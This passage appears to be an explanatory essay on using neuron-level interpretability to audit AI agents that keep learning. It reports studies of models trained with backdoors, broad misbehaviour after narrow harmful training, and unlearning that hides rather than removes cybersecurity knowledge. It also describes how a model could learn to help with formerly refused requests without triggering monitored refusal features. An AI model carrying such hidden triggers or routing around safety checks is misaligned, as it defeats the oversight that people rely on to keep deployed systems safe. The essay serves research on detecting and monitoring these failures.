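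Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Each fact was spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to it. If these results hold for larger models, researchers could describe an update in terms of neurons they already understand.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that Cammarata's findings change the overall picture much and thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda worries that understanding some of what each neuron does would not guarantee a complete understanding of the model, because neurons that are harmless on their own might do something dangerous in combination. GPT-2 XL, an early language model, has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs.

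This objection matters even more for future abilities than for present ones, because a new ability may combine old parts in a new way. Lindsey's account of Anthropic's priorities also suggests that a full reading of a model's internals is not close. The team used to focus on breaking models down into parts and explaining how the parts work together, but over the past year it has moved towards work that could improve safety within 18 months.

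### Comparing a model before and after an update

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) applied their method to models that researchers had trained to misbehave. Some had backdoors, which make a model behave differently when it sees a trigger. Others misbehaved in general after narrow training on harmful material, or had picked up another model's traits from data that seemed unrelated to those traits. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. They found neurons behind the trained behaviour and built methods that helped an auditor discover it from the weights.

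The training had mostly reused functions that neurons already had. This is encouraging for monitoring systems that keep learning, because an auditor would not need new terms to describe what neurons do after each update. However, deliberate training had given each of these models a particular behaviour. Months of varied experience might change many neurons for many different reasons, which could make the changes that matter much harder to pick out.

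Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, in some cases through a mechanism like a backdoor. A model that fails a test may therefore lack the knowledge and need a great deal of material to gain it, as the models trained on filtered data did, or it may still have the knowledge and need only a small update to start using it. Analysis of the weights can help tell these cases apart, which is probably its most useful contribution at present to judging what a system could learn.

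Barez proposes checking after every update whether known safety mechanisms still work. Testing a model's refusals from the outside means choosing prompts from an enormous range. If researchers knew that 50 features inside the model produced its refusals, they could check those 50 features directly. Barez compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while its engine modifies itself. The check might require little enough computation to run on every batch of updates, and it might detect damage before the model's behaviour changed.

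Park and colleagues' experiment slightly supports this last hope, since the model's internal map formed before its predictions improved. But the delay was short, and the model was learning from context, not through weight updates. Barez acknowledges that there are no mature methods for tracking mechanisms as a model learns. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained for the purpose, but they did better than searches for keywords or similar text.

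Even a reliable check of this kind would cover only mechanisms that researchers had already found. A model's refusal features could survive while it learned to help with requests it used to refuse, in a way that never activates those features. Developers could also watch for the mechanism behind a dangerous ability if they had seen it in another model, such as one they had trained to be dangerous. They could not do this for an ability that no model has yet shown.

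### What a perfect reading would leave open

Suppose researchers could explain every neuron in an agent and every way the neurons work together. They could then make conditional predictions of the form

if the agent receives material M, it will gain ability A

for any M they chose to examine. But nothing inside the agent determines which material it will receive.

The same applies to tools that nobody has released yet. Researchers could test the agent on descriptions of imaginary tools, but they would have to guess which ones to imagine.

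Other agents are even harder to account for, because they learn too. If the agent being studied shares a folder with a stronger agent, the stronger one could later add a skill file containing a method that the weaker one would never have found. Researchers would then also need to understand the stronger agent and know what its users and the agents it works with will teach it.
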